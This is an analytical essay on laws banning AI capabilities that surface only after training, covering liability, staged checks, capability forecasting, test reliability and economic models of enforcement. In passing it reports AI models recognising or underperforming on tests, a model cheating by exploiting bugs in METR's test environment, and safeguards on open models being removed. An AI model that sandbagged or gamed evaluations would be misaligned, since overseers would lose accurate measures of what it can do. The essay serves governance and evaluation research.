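# Banning AI capabilities that can only be confirmed after training: liability, staged checks and strict liability

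## Why a violation may be known only after training

Several proposed laws would forbid AI systems that can do certain things, even if they never do them. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has written a *UK ASI Draft Bill* with a similar aim. A banned capability is an ability that such a law forbids.

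Most prohibitions apply to actions, but a ban on an AI capability applies to the result of training, which a developer often cannot predict. Two companies might start nearly identical training runs, and months later one might have a lawful model and the other an illegal one. At the start, the companies and the regulator may not have known which model would be illegal, and by the time anyone can tell, the model that the law was meant to prevent already exists.

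### How a model gets its capabilities

A model gets its abilities from training rather than from developers programming each one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The whole computation is called the training run, and people usually measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses (10^26, for example).

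The resulting base model is unfinished. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples or rewards it for good answers, testing it between rounds until the results are satisfactory. The developer then connects the model to other software, for example to give it web access or let it plan and carry out long tasks. Each of these steps can add abilities or bring out existing ones. To find out everything the model can do, testers have to do similar work, called elicitation, in which they try different prompts, tools and extra training. If the model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

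There are roughly five points at which someone could learn of a banned capability.

| Point | What someone could know | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The developer's aims, its data and training compute, and forecasts from smaller models | Change the plan or not start |
| Mid-run | Test results from snapshots, which are saved copies of the unfinished model | Stop early |
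| End of run | Test results from the base model, which may understate what post-training will bring out | Secure or delete the model, or leave it as it is |
| After further training | Results of fuller tests, with tools and with the safeguards off | Restrict staff use, withhold release |
| After release | What users and outside testers find, including after they modify the model | Withdraw access, unless the weights are public |

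The exception in the last row matters because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and others can train the model further on their own machines. Whether the original developer should be responsible for a capability that someone else added is a separate question from whether it should be responsible for one that emerged unexpectedly from its own training.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how a developer learns what its model can do, although no law banned any of its capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely, starting on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws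 in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally and would give it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Six weeks passed between the first wide internal use and the announcement. If a law had banned this ability, it is not obvious whether the company would have broken the law when training produced the ability, when a test revealed it, or when staff kept using the model afterwards. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered any of these events.

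A single test at the end of the training run would not have settled what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluations, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. That concerns how the model acted rather than what it was able to do, but capabilities can also come to light late. British government testers published updated results the month after the announcement, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that these showed improvement within versions of a model as well as between releases.

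### Rules about results and rules about conduct

Road traffic law has both result rules and conduct rules, and the distinction also applies to AI bans. A rule against injuring a pedestrian is a result rule, because a driver breaks it only if someone is injured. A rule against running a red light is a conduct rule, so a police officer can see the violation as it occurs, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A ban on a capability is a result rule, while a ban on training a large model without a permit is a conduct rule.

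A separate choice is whether liability depends on fault, meaning the driver's state of mind or lack of care. To convict someone of careless driving, a prosecutor must show carelessness. Speeding is a strict liability offence in many places, so a driver who was over the limit is liable even if the speedometer was broken. Strict liability can go with a rule about conduct, such as a speed limit, or a rule about results. For example, a shop that sells contaminated food may be strictly liable even if its kitchen was clean.

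The driving licence is an example of prior approval, where an activity is illegal until an authority has allowed it. The blood-alcohol limit is a proxy threshold. Lawmakers care about impaired driving, but they regulate alcohol because it is much easier to measure at the roadside than impairment. The limit therefore rules out some drivers who would have got home safely and misses some who are too exhausted to do so.

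Training compute is the usual proxy threshold for AI. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so a compute limit avoids the problem of discovering a violation only after training. But training compute may be becoming a less reliable measure of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

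### What the developer could foresee

Suppose that a law banned models able to break into corporate networks without human help, and that three developers each produced one.

The first developer wanted the ability, so it trained the model on thousands of break-in exercises and rewarded successful break-ins. Ordinary criminal law deals with this fairly easily, because the training data and internal plans show the developer's purpose, and an authority could act on an attempt before the training run finished.

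The second developer wanted a model that was good at programming. But its smaller models had been getting steadily better at breaking into computer systems, and it went ahead despite forecasting that the next one would probably cross the prohibited threshold. This is closer to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In such a case, the law can specifically require a developer to stop or request permission as soon as it forecasts a probable violation.

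The third developer forecast honestly and competently, but the ability appeared anyway. A penalty for producing it cannot have guided any decision about this run in particular. It could only have discouraged training in general or encouraged more spending on forecasts, which may be worth having but is a less targeted effect. The law can still influence what the developer does next by requiring it to stop, report the finding and secure the model.

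A developer that never makes a forecast can also truthfully say that it foresaw nothing. If honest surprise is a complete defence, developers have a financial incentive not to forecast. One remedy is a projection duty, which would require developers to forecast the result before training starts and hold them responsible for how they made the forecast. A developer would then be at fault for a careless forecast even if it did not foresee the result.

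Mythos Preview does not fit neatly into any of the three cases. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its hacking abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So Anthropic was not the first developer. It was hardly the third either, because further improvement in hacking was to be expected, even if the size of the jump may have been a surprise. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tracked such abilities since 2023, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

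What a company can foresee can change during training. It may begin a run with no reason to expect a banned capability, see warning signs in a snapshot of the model halfway through, and carry on. Under a law based only on what the company knew on the first day, it would not be at fault, so fault has to be assessed again at each later decision to continue.

### Can a better definition solve the problem?

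One response is that the difficulty comes from how people draft these bans. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, argued this in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (September 2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. Some proposals Hernandez had seen would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, and that after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. In her view, the law should instead ban the measurable precursors that make catastrophe possible, with strict liability. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses measures such as test explosions, kilograms of plutonium and missile ranges. For AI she suggested, as illustrations only, thresholds for autonomous replication (a system's ability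 to copy itself and keep running without help), large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

Hernandez was answering an earlier forum post, which had asked whether vague definitions are much of an obstacle when the legal system uses them all the time. Murder, for instance, depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly, yet courts still decide murder cases. She replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expected companies to treat any vague line backed by fines as they treat tax law, by having their lawyers look for whatever is just barely legal.

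Her point about extinction is right, but it applies to fewer proposals than she first suggested. She agreed that her claim had been too broad after a commenter objected that most of the bans he had heard of limited training compute or chips. Her own proposal has a larger gap. Plutonium is an input that an inspector can weigh before anyone builds a bomb, whereas autonomous replication and deception are capabilities that a developer discovers by training a model and then testing it. Banning replication instead of extinction is an improvement because the law would apply before the catastrophe, though still not before the training run.

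Her legal analogies have the same weakness. She cites European data protection law, under which a company can be fined for poor security even without a breach. That rule governs conduct, so the company can check its own compliance at any time. She also cites European product liability law, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took all possible care. That is strict liability for a result, but it compensates people the product has harmed. Neither example shows that strict liability works for a result that has harmed nobody and that the defendant could not observe when it acted.

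Precision is also harder to get than her argument implies, even when a company is applying its own rules with no prosecutor involved. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI could compress two years of progress in AI research into one. To decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed it, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who put their productivity gain at around fourfold on average, and then estimated how much of that gain would turn into faster overall progress. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Another threshold is whether a model could "significantly" help dangerous actors with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading many existing models already do so, and says it will probably rewrite the text.

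The murder comparison is no better, though for a different reason from the one Hernandez gives. In a murder trial, the vague part is the defendant's state of mind, while the death is usually a plain fact. Under a capability ban, the result itself is in doubt, because a court would have to decide what the model can do and then whether that amounts to, for example, matching human performance "across a broad range of domains", in the words of the Sanders and Casar summary.

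Vague law can sometimes work. A commenter with experience of Japan's tax authority said that it punishes companies for breaking the spirit of the rules but also publishes detailed answers to their questions, so companies avoid doing anything close to a violation. Companies can do this because they choose how to arrange their taxes, whereas a developer can stay well within a vague limit on capabilities only if it knows roughly what its next model will be able to do. This suggests that vague standards belong in rules about conduct, such as a duty to take reasonable care when forecasting a model's capabilities, because a court can compare what the developer did with what others do.

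Proxy thresholds avoid this vagueness but can miss the law's purpose. Another commenter gave the example of the former US ban on assault weapons, which he thought largely regulated how rifles looked and left more powerful hunting guns on sale. A third proposed that the law treat every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable. A developer could show this by training only on narrow data, by staying under a compute limit, or by getting approval after small experiments and a forecast. Someone objected that the same logic would treat a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon until proven otherwise. The proposal is a system of prior approval rather than a definition, but it was the only suggestion in the exchange that spelled out what a developer should do before a large training run whose result nobody knows.

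Better drafting helps, but a legislature must still settle three questions. The first is who is liable when a model turns out to have a banned capability, which could be the company that trained the model, the executives who approved the run, or someone who modified it later, and whether that liability depends on fault. The second is which staged checks to require, meaning the points before, during and after training at which a developer must test, report or get permission before continuing. The third is whether strict liability should attach to skipping a check, to possessing the capability, or only to the harm that follows. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) takes the last approach and would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable if they cause catastrophic harm. Its reason is that victims cannot prove negligence when a few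 companies hold the evidence. That reason applies less strongly to a ban on capabilities, because a regulator, unlike a victim, can have the power to demand the records during the training run.

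## Experiments on predicting and testing for a capability

Before training starts, a developer can usually predict the finished model's loss quite accurately. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. But a capability ban concerns what the model can do, and any particular ability is much harder to predict from loss.

### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's loss and its size, data and training compute. In its simplest form, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that further training could still eliminate. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model.

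Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that a large model's loss can be predicted from small models, but they doubt the next step, which is to predict scores on particular tasks, such as answering exam questions, from that loss. A common method fits a second curve to the small models' results, of the form y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where y is the score on the task and x is the model's perplexity, a version of loss measured on a fixed body of text. The developer estimates a, b and c from the small models, then inserts the perplexity it expects the large model to reach.

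Lourie and colleagues checked how often tasks follow such a formula by sorting published results on 46 well-known tasks by the shape of the curve. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell as the models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, or stayed low and then climbed steeply.

Small changes in method could also change the conclusions. On one question-answering task, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues then compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and found that three tasks followed different trends. On a commonsense quiz, one group's results formed a clean curve and the other's an irregular one. The second group had offered fewer answer choices, and there were other differences in method.

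The 39% is based on standard academic tests, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous capabilities that a developer could foresee. The models in the second group's data also had at most a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. At least one missing trend appeared once the researchers looked at models with a wider range of losses, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. For a projection duty, the more important finding is that a curve that worked in one setting may fail in another. A method's success elsewhere is therefore weak evidence, and a law could reasonably require a developer to show that its forecasting method would have predicted the performance of its own earlier models.

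### The dispute over sudden capabilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and called them emergent. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then their scores climbed steeply. A developer who had only small models to test would have had no warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and earns no credit unless every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. The underlying skill may have improved steadily, and researchers who gave credit for each step would have seen that improvement before the jump.

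Changing the score does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" under other measures. Even where Schaeffer's explanation holds, it gives a developer limited help, because a law against breaking into networks applies to whole break-ins, and small errors in forecasting the steps become large errors in forecasting the whole. In the 20-step example, a developer that expects 95% accuracy per step, give or take four points, has to allow for an overall success rate between 15% and 82%.

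With partial-credit scoring, a developer can see that a capability is approaching without knowing which training run will produce it. This is enough to support a duty to look for early signs, but it is weaker support for punishing a developer because its forecast named the wrong model.

### Newer ways of forecasting

Forecasts improve when the small models and the large one are trained in nearly the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. A developer could create such conditions by training a series of small models with the same recipe as the planned large one. But it would then have to keep to that recipe, and post-training can shift scores substantially even when pre-training compute stays the same.

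Another approach replaces general loss with loss on the task itself, for instance by measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. This tends to change more smoothly than the share of questions the model gets right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that the approach requires a closed set of answers, and that it is unsettled whether task loss tracks the performance people care about. The first objection is serious for a capability ban because a task such as copying oneself to another computer and staying there has no closed set of correct answers. Task loss is therefore better suited to forecasting the capabilities that legislators worry about least.

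Models with equal general loss tend to perform similarly, but the same paper cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Other researchers have linked particular abilities to particular levels of loss. A developer could watch for such a level during a training run, but only if someone had already trained a model past that level and identified it.

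*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the best results, using a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from how its accuracy has changed so far and its losses on individual fragments of text. The network was trained on publicly available snapshots of open-source models. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

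An average error of two points would be small enough for most regulatory purposes, but an average can hide a few large errors, and a ban is likely to concern the unusual cases. Because the method starts from observed accuracies, it is better suited to a check halfway through a training run than to one at the planning stage. This is a reason to require developers to update their forecasts during training, when they have more data.

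### Why a test at the end of training is not final

After training, the developer can test the model directly, but the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its capabilities (elicitation). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing set-up unless it also describes the elicitation. It cites the evaluation company Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools and then succeed with better support. It also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found in 2024 that, on certain tasks requiring a model to act on its own, differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions.

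If test results for a banned capability depend on how much effort testers make, a model could pass a cursory test and later fail a thorough one with the same weights. A developer that wanted to pass would also have a reason to test lightly. The law would therefore have to set a minimum testing effort, including the tools and the amount of further training that testers must try.

Safeguards also make capabilities harder to test, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open models with and without their safeguards and found that the gap in dangerous capability widened as models grew. It covered only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and measured dangerous capability indirectly, by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. Still, anyone who downloads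 an open model can try to remove its safeguards, so a test that leaves them on understates the capability that person could have.

Models may also recognise tests or underperform on them, which makes a clean result less reassuring than the score alone would suggest.

### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

Capability tests are starting to have too few difficult tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends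 and information from Anthropic. A regulator that had to prove from test results alone that the model lacked this capability could not have done so.

The same month, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Whether to count such an attempt as a failure depends partly on the test's purpose. Someone measuring programming skill might give it no marks, while someone enforcing a ban on hacking might regard it as evidence of the banned capability.

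METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model completes it 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much easier to establish than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic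 error as large as the spread between people.

A legal threshold would be a specific level, such as a ban on models with a time horizon above 40 hours. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current doubling time, that factor is about four months of progress, so two competent testers could disagree about which of a company's successive models had broken the law.

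The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that extrapolated from its progress between three and 30 minutes would have expected the next tenfold gain too soon.

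A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, shows how these problems combine. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model measured about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to tell strong models apart. By November, the figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original guess, though METR had changed the tasks and the numbers are not directly comparable. A court deciding whether a developer's forecast was careless could run into the same difficulty, since it would need to know how capable the model turned out to be.

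All these figures are for tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR needed people to assess work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, but that newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

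Real work can also differ from test work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what the gap means. Under a ban on systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, the choice of tasks could decide whether a system is covered.

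### A trial with real people in a laboratory

Some bans would depend on what a model enables people to do, and a test of the model alone cannot measure that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. By the time of the trial, the leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

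The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

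Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at one of the separate tasks, growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without AI), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

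This result is not strong evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have benefited more from the same models, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

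The trial shows that high scores on written tests need not translate into an equally large advantage in the laboratory. Some of these models might have been illegal under a law that defined the banned capability by a score on such a test. If the law instead banned models that greatly increase a beginner's chance of success, a prosecutor relying on this trial would probably have lost. A legislature has to choose between these definitions, and the second, which is closer to the actual danger, takes much longer to apply. Two of the companies had released new models before the eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and the paper did not appear until February 2026.

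Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would finish. They expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial, whereas Cotra thought in March that she had expected too little from AI in her January forecast. A law that relies on forecasts has to allow for honest errors in both directions.

### What a test result proves

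Suppose that 5% of training runs produce a model with the banned capability, and that a test catches 80% of these models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 would violate the ban. The test would flag 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 95 of the 1,900 lawful models.

That makes 175 flagged models, of which 80 violate the ban, so a flagged model has about a 46% chance of being in violation. Of the 1,825 models with a clean result, 20 violate it, or about 1.1%. Most flagged models are lawful, even though the test is fairly accurate, because lawful models far outnumber those that violate the ban.

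The answer changes a great deal with the share of runs that produce a violation, even if the test stays the same:

| Assumed share of runs that violate the ban | Chance of a violation after a flag | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |

Forecasts therefore still matter after the test. If a developer recorded a sound forecast of a 30% chance of a violation before training, a flag from the test is strong evidence of a violation, and there is reason to keep testing even after a clean result.

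In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Under the 5% assumption, a single flag would fall just short of that standard and far short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Strict liability does not solve this, because the prosecutor must still prove that the model has the capability. If the law treated a flag as conclusive, 95 of the 175 developers it held liable would have lawful models.

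A flag could still justify temporary measures, such as securing the model and testing it again, depending on how damaging a wrongful stop would be. If a second test of the same quality also flagged the model, the probability of a violation would rise to about 93%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Errors probably would not be independent if the tests shared tasks or elicitation methods, so different testers should run the second test using different methods.

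Putting the burden of proof on the developer would change who bears the uncertainty. A developer that had to show its model was lawful could point to a clean test result, which would raise the chance of compliance from 95% to 98.9%. But a regulator that approved every model with a clean result would approve a fifth of the violating models. If weaker elicitation meant the test caught only half of the violating models, a clean result would leave a 2.7% chance of a violation, and the regulator would approve the other half.

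A test that finds no banned capability should count in a developer's favour only if there is a record of how the test was run. A court can establish from documents and witnesses whether the developer ran the required tests, which tools it gave the model and how long the testers spent, even when nobody can say with confidence what the model can do.

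## Economic models of liability, permits and staged checks

Authorities can act against a dangerous training run before it starts, when the developer skips a required step, when a test reveals a banned capability, or after the model has harmed someone. Economists have studied this choice of timing since the 1970s, mostly using examples such as car accidents and nuclear power plants. They ask which rules lead people to take precautions worth their cost and to avoid activities whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

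### Acting before or after the harm

In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice as one between monitoring inputs, such as speeding, and monitoring outputs, such as accidents. This roughly matches the distinction between conduct rules and result rules. If drivers pay for accidents, they can look for the cheapest way to avoid them, and courts need to examine only the few journeys that end in one. Monitoring inputs makes more sense when it is cheap or when harm is difficult to trace. A banned capability is hard to classify because it is both an output of training and an input to any later harm.

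Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, took the question of timing further in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993), which classifies legal methods by when they apply, what sanction they use and who enforces them. A later book chapter, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003), gives examples of each stage. The state can lock the doors of a power plant, fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even if no fire occurs, or make someone pay after the damage is done. Shavell favours waiting until harm occurs if companies know much more than the state about how dangerous an activity is, because harm is itself evidence of danger. He favours earlier action if the state knows more, or if penalties would not deter because offenders are hard to catch or cannot pay.

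Shavell illustrates the last point with an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is undesirable. If the person pays only when harm occurs, liability deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, which equals the benefit. Assets of 50 are enough if the person is certain to pay for the act itself.

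Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, knowledge of the risk somewhat favours liability, since a developer knows its own data and methods best, although a regulator may have seen results from several companies. Ability to pay favours regulation if the feared harm is a catastrophe. The chance that a developer would escape a lawsuit also favours regulation, because it may be hard to show which model helped with a cyberattack.

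Liability usually costs less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs. Checking millions of cars is expensive, but checking a small number of very large training runs is much less so.

### Why liability for harm can fail to deter

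The first three values in the table below come from the previous section's example of an imperfect test. The others are for comparing legal rules. All the values are invented and are not estimates of the real danger.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Chance that the run produces a banned model | 5% |
| t | Chance that the test flags a banned model | 80% |
| e | Chance that the test flags a lawful model | 5% |
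| g | Gain from finishing the run, after its costs | $2bn |
| k | Chance that a banned model causes a catastrophe | 10% |
| h | Harm from the catastrophe | $1,000bn ($1tn) |
| y | The company's assets | $100bn |
| c | Cost of a check halfway through | $0.1bn |

The expected harm is v·k·h, or 5% × 10% × $1,000bn = $5bn. This is more than the company's $2bn gain, so society, including the company, would be $3bn better off without the run.

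But the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected damages are v·k·y, or 5% × 10% × $100bn = $0.5bn. It expects a net gain of $1.5bn, so it starts the run, even under strict liability and even if a court would certainly order it to pay for all the harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses the general case. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. It then treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to its assets, so it engages in too many dangerous activities and takes too little care in them.

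The company would need assets of g/(v·k), which is $400bn, to be deterred from this run. Some technology companies have a market value above that, but a company's shares might be worth much less after its model caused a catastrophe. If victims had an even chance of tracing the harm to the company, the required assets would double to $800bn.

### A fine for producing the banned model

Suppose instead that the law fines a developer for producing a banned model, whether or not the model causes harm. If the authority catches 80% of violations, the chance of a fine is v·t, or 4%. To deter the company, the fine F must be at least g/(v·t) = $2bn / 4% = $50bn. The company can pay this, so the fine can deter it, whereas liability for harm could not.

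A fine of $50bn is just enough to deter this run, but too small to make the company take full account of the danger. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives the standard formula for acts of different severity, which sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, if the offender can pay that much. A banned model causes expected harm of k·h, or $100bn, so the fine would be $125bn, which is more than the company's assets. Even a fine that took all of those assets would deter only runs with gains of up to $4bn, although a run with a gain of $4.5bn would still do more harm than good.

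The required fine also rises as the detection rate falls. If the authority caught only 40% of violations, it would have to threaten the whole $100bn to deter the original run.

These calculations assume that the authority fines only models that really have the capability. If it fined every flagged model $50bn, a developer certain that its model would be lawful would still face a 5% chance of a fine. That is an expected cost of $2.5bn, so the developer would give up a harmless run worth $2bn. Large penalties therefore require much better proof than a single flag.

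### A check halfway through the run

Now suppose the developer spends $0.1bn testing a snapshot halfway through training and stops if the test flags it. Assume for now that the test works as well on the snapshot as on the finished model, and that stopping prevents the harm.

The test misses 20% of banned models, so expected harm falls from $5bn to $1bn. The developer also has to give up some runs. It stops 4% of runs because the test correctly flags a banned model, and another 4.75% because of a false alarm. With 8.75% of runs stopped, the expected gain falls from $2bn to $1.825bn. The net value of the run is:

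g·[1 − v·t − (1 − v)·e] − c − v·(1 − t)·k·h

This comes to $1.825bn − $0.1bn − $1bn = $0.725bn. With the check, the run is worth doing, whereas without it the run was $3bn worse than doing nothing.

The result depends heavily on how likely a banned model was in the first place:

| Chance of a banned model | Net value without the check | Net value with the check | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
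| 0.1% | +$1.90bn | +$1.78bn | Run without the check |
| 1% | +$1.00bn | +$1.59bn | Run with the check |
| 5% | −$3.00bn | +$0.73bn | Run with the check |
| 10% | −$8.00bn | −$0.35bn | Do not start |
| 30% | −$28.00bn | −$4.65bn | Do not start |

The check is worth its cost once the chance of a banned model passes about 0.25%, and above about 8.4% the run is not worth starting even with the check. A regulator therefore needs a forecast before the run, but a rough one is enough for this purpose, because the right decision is the same whether the true chance is 2% or 5%.

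The quality of the test matters more. If weak elicitation meant the test caught only 50% of banned models instead of 80%, the checked run would have a net value of −$0.745bn. The test has to catch at least 65% for the run to be worthwhile. A capability that appears only in the second half of training or in post-training has the same effect as a weaker test, which is a reason to test more than once.

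The check's value also depends on how much harm stopping prevents, since the harm may happen anyway if someone steals the snapshot or a competitor soon trains a similar model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the check is worthwhile only if stopping prevents at least about 82% of the harm that a flagged model would have caused. The money already spent on a stopped run matters less, because the check would remain worthwhile unless each stopped run wasted more than $8.3bn.

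Under liability for harm, the developer might run this check voluntarily. The check would save it $0.4bn in expected damages and cost $0.275bn, including the gains it gives up, leaving it $0.125bn better off. If the check raised a flag, the developer would rather stop than risk its assets. But a developer with less than about $69bn in assets would skip the check, and so would the original developer if victims could trace the harm to it only half the time.

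A developer that is willing to run the check may still make the wrong decision about whether to start training. This company would expect to profit from a checked run until the chance of a banned model reached about 51%, but society starts to lose at 8.4%. That gap is the main economic argument for requiring developers to get permission before training, based on a forecast, as well as requiring a check.

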